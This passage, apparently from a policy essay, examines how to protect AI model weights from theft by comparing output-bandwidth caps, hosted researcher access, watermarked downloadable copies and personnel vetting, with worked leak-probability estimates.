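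The cap protects small files less well. At Nevo's suggested 100 bits per second, a two-gigabyte scientific model would take about five years to extract, but 2,000 pages of plain text, as much as Ding took, would take less than six days. The same limit would be far too low for a model that serves the public. If a popular service sent a billion bits per second, a thief who took over the whole stream could extract a terabyte in just over two hours. A low cap therefore suits a model the company uses for its own research, the main case Thiergart and colleagues had in mind.

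Hosted access extends these limits to outsiders, as in the trusted research environments proposed for biological data. Researchers send in questions or programs and receive the results, but the weights stay on the developer's system. For many purposes, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous advice, this works as well as having a copy. Studying how the model works inside is harder. In a large model, one layer may produce 8,192 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Recording them for a million words would create about 16 gigabytes of data, which would take more than 40 years to send at 100 bits per second. The researcher would have to analyze the data on the developer's system and take away only a summary.

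Scientists have other reasons to prefer a copy of the weights. The developer could see their unpublished ideas, charge for computing time, or withdraw the model before anyone had checked their results. An independent host could ease the worry about unpublished ideas, and a promise to keep old models available would ease the worry about withdrawal.

### Why a downloaded copy escapes most of these limits

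A biologist with restricted weights on a laptop can open the file without a colleague's approval. An ordinary home connection could upload a two-gigabyte model within minutes, and the developer would have no log of the theft.

The developer can still require a signed agreement and mark each file, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. But the copy from Mistral's customer leaked despite its watermark. A determined leaker could also try to remove the mark or claim a hacker took the file.

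That claim would sometimes be true. The leak formula works for copies as well as people, with p as the chance that someone steals a given copy in a year. If 20,000 researchers each keep a copy on their computer for five years, and the chance of theft from each computer is one in 10,000 per year, at least one theft is almost certain. Investigating the researchers' characters would not make their computers more secure.

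A developer that shares copies widely should therefore assume that the model will become public, even if it vets every recipient. That may be acceptable for a model whose release would do little harm. If a leak would be catastrophic, vetting isn't enough to justify letting recipients download the model.

### Why vetting still matters

Supporters of vetting can answer that all these safeguards rely on people. Someone has to approve transfers, sign programs, set the data cap and carry the encrypted drives between buildings. An engineer who maintains the enclave may be able to weaken it, much as Joshua Schulte used the administrator rights the CIA had left him. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one custodian with the highest Sensitivity Level in any two-person approval involving weights. That rule offers little protection if the custodians are corrupt or careless.

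This is a strong argument for vetting a small group thoroughly. Suppose that good technical limits leave only 20 of the 300 people able to get the weights out. If the risk of a leak is one in 10,000 per person per year, the five-year chance of a leak falls from 14 percent to 1 percent. If vetting then halved the risk from each of the 20, the chance would fall to 0.5 percent. The limits account for most of the reduction in this example, and they also make the vetting more practical, because a company could interview 20 people every year, talk to those around them and notice when something had changed.

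The example assumes that the limits work as designed and that the company knows who the 20 people are. An outside expert could test the second assumption by asking who can change the software that enforces the limits, who can restore a backup, and who can enter the building at night. If 200 people could do these things, the company would need to fix that before spending more on investigations.
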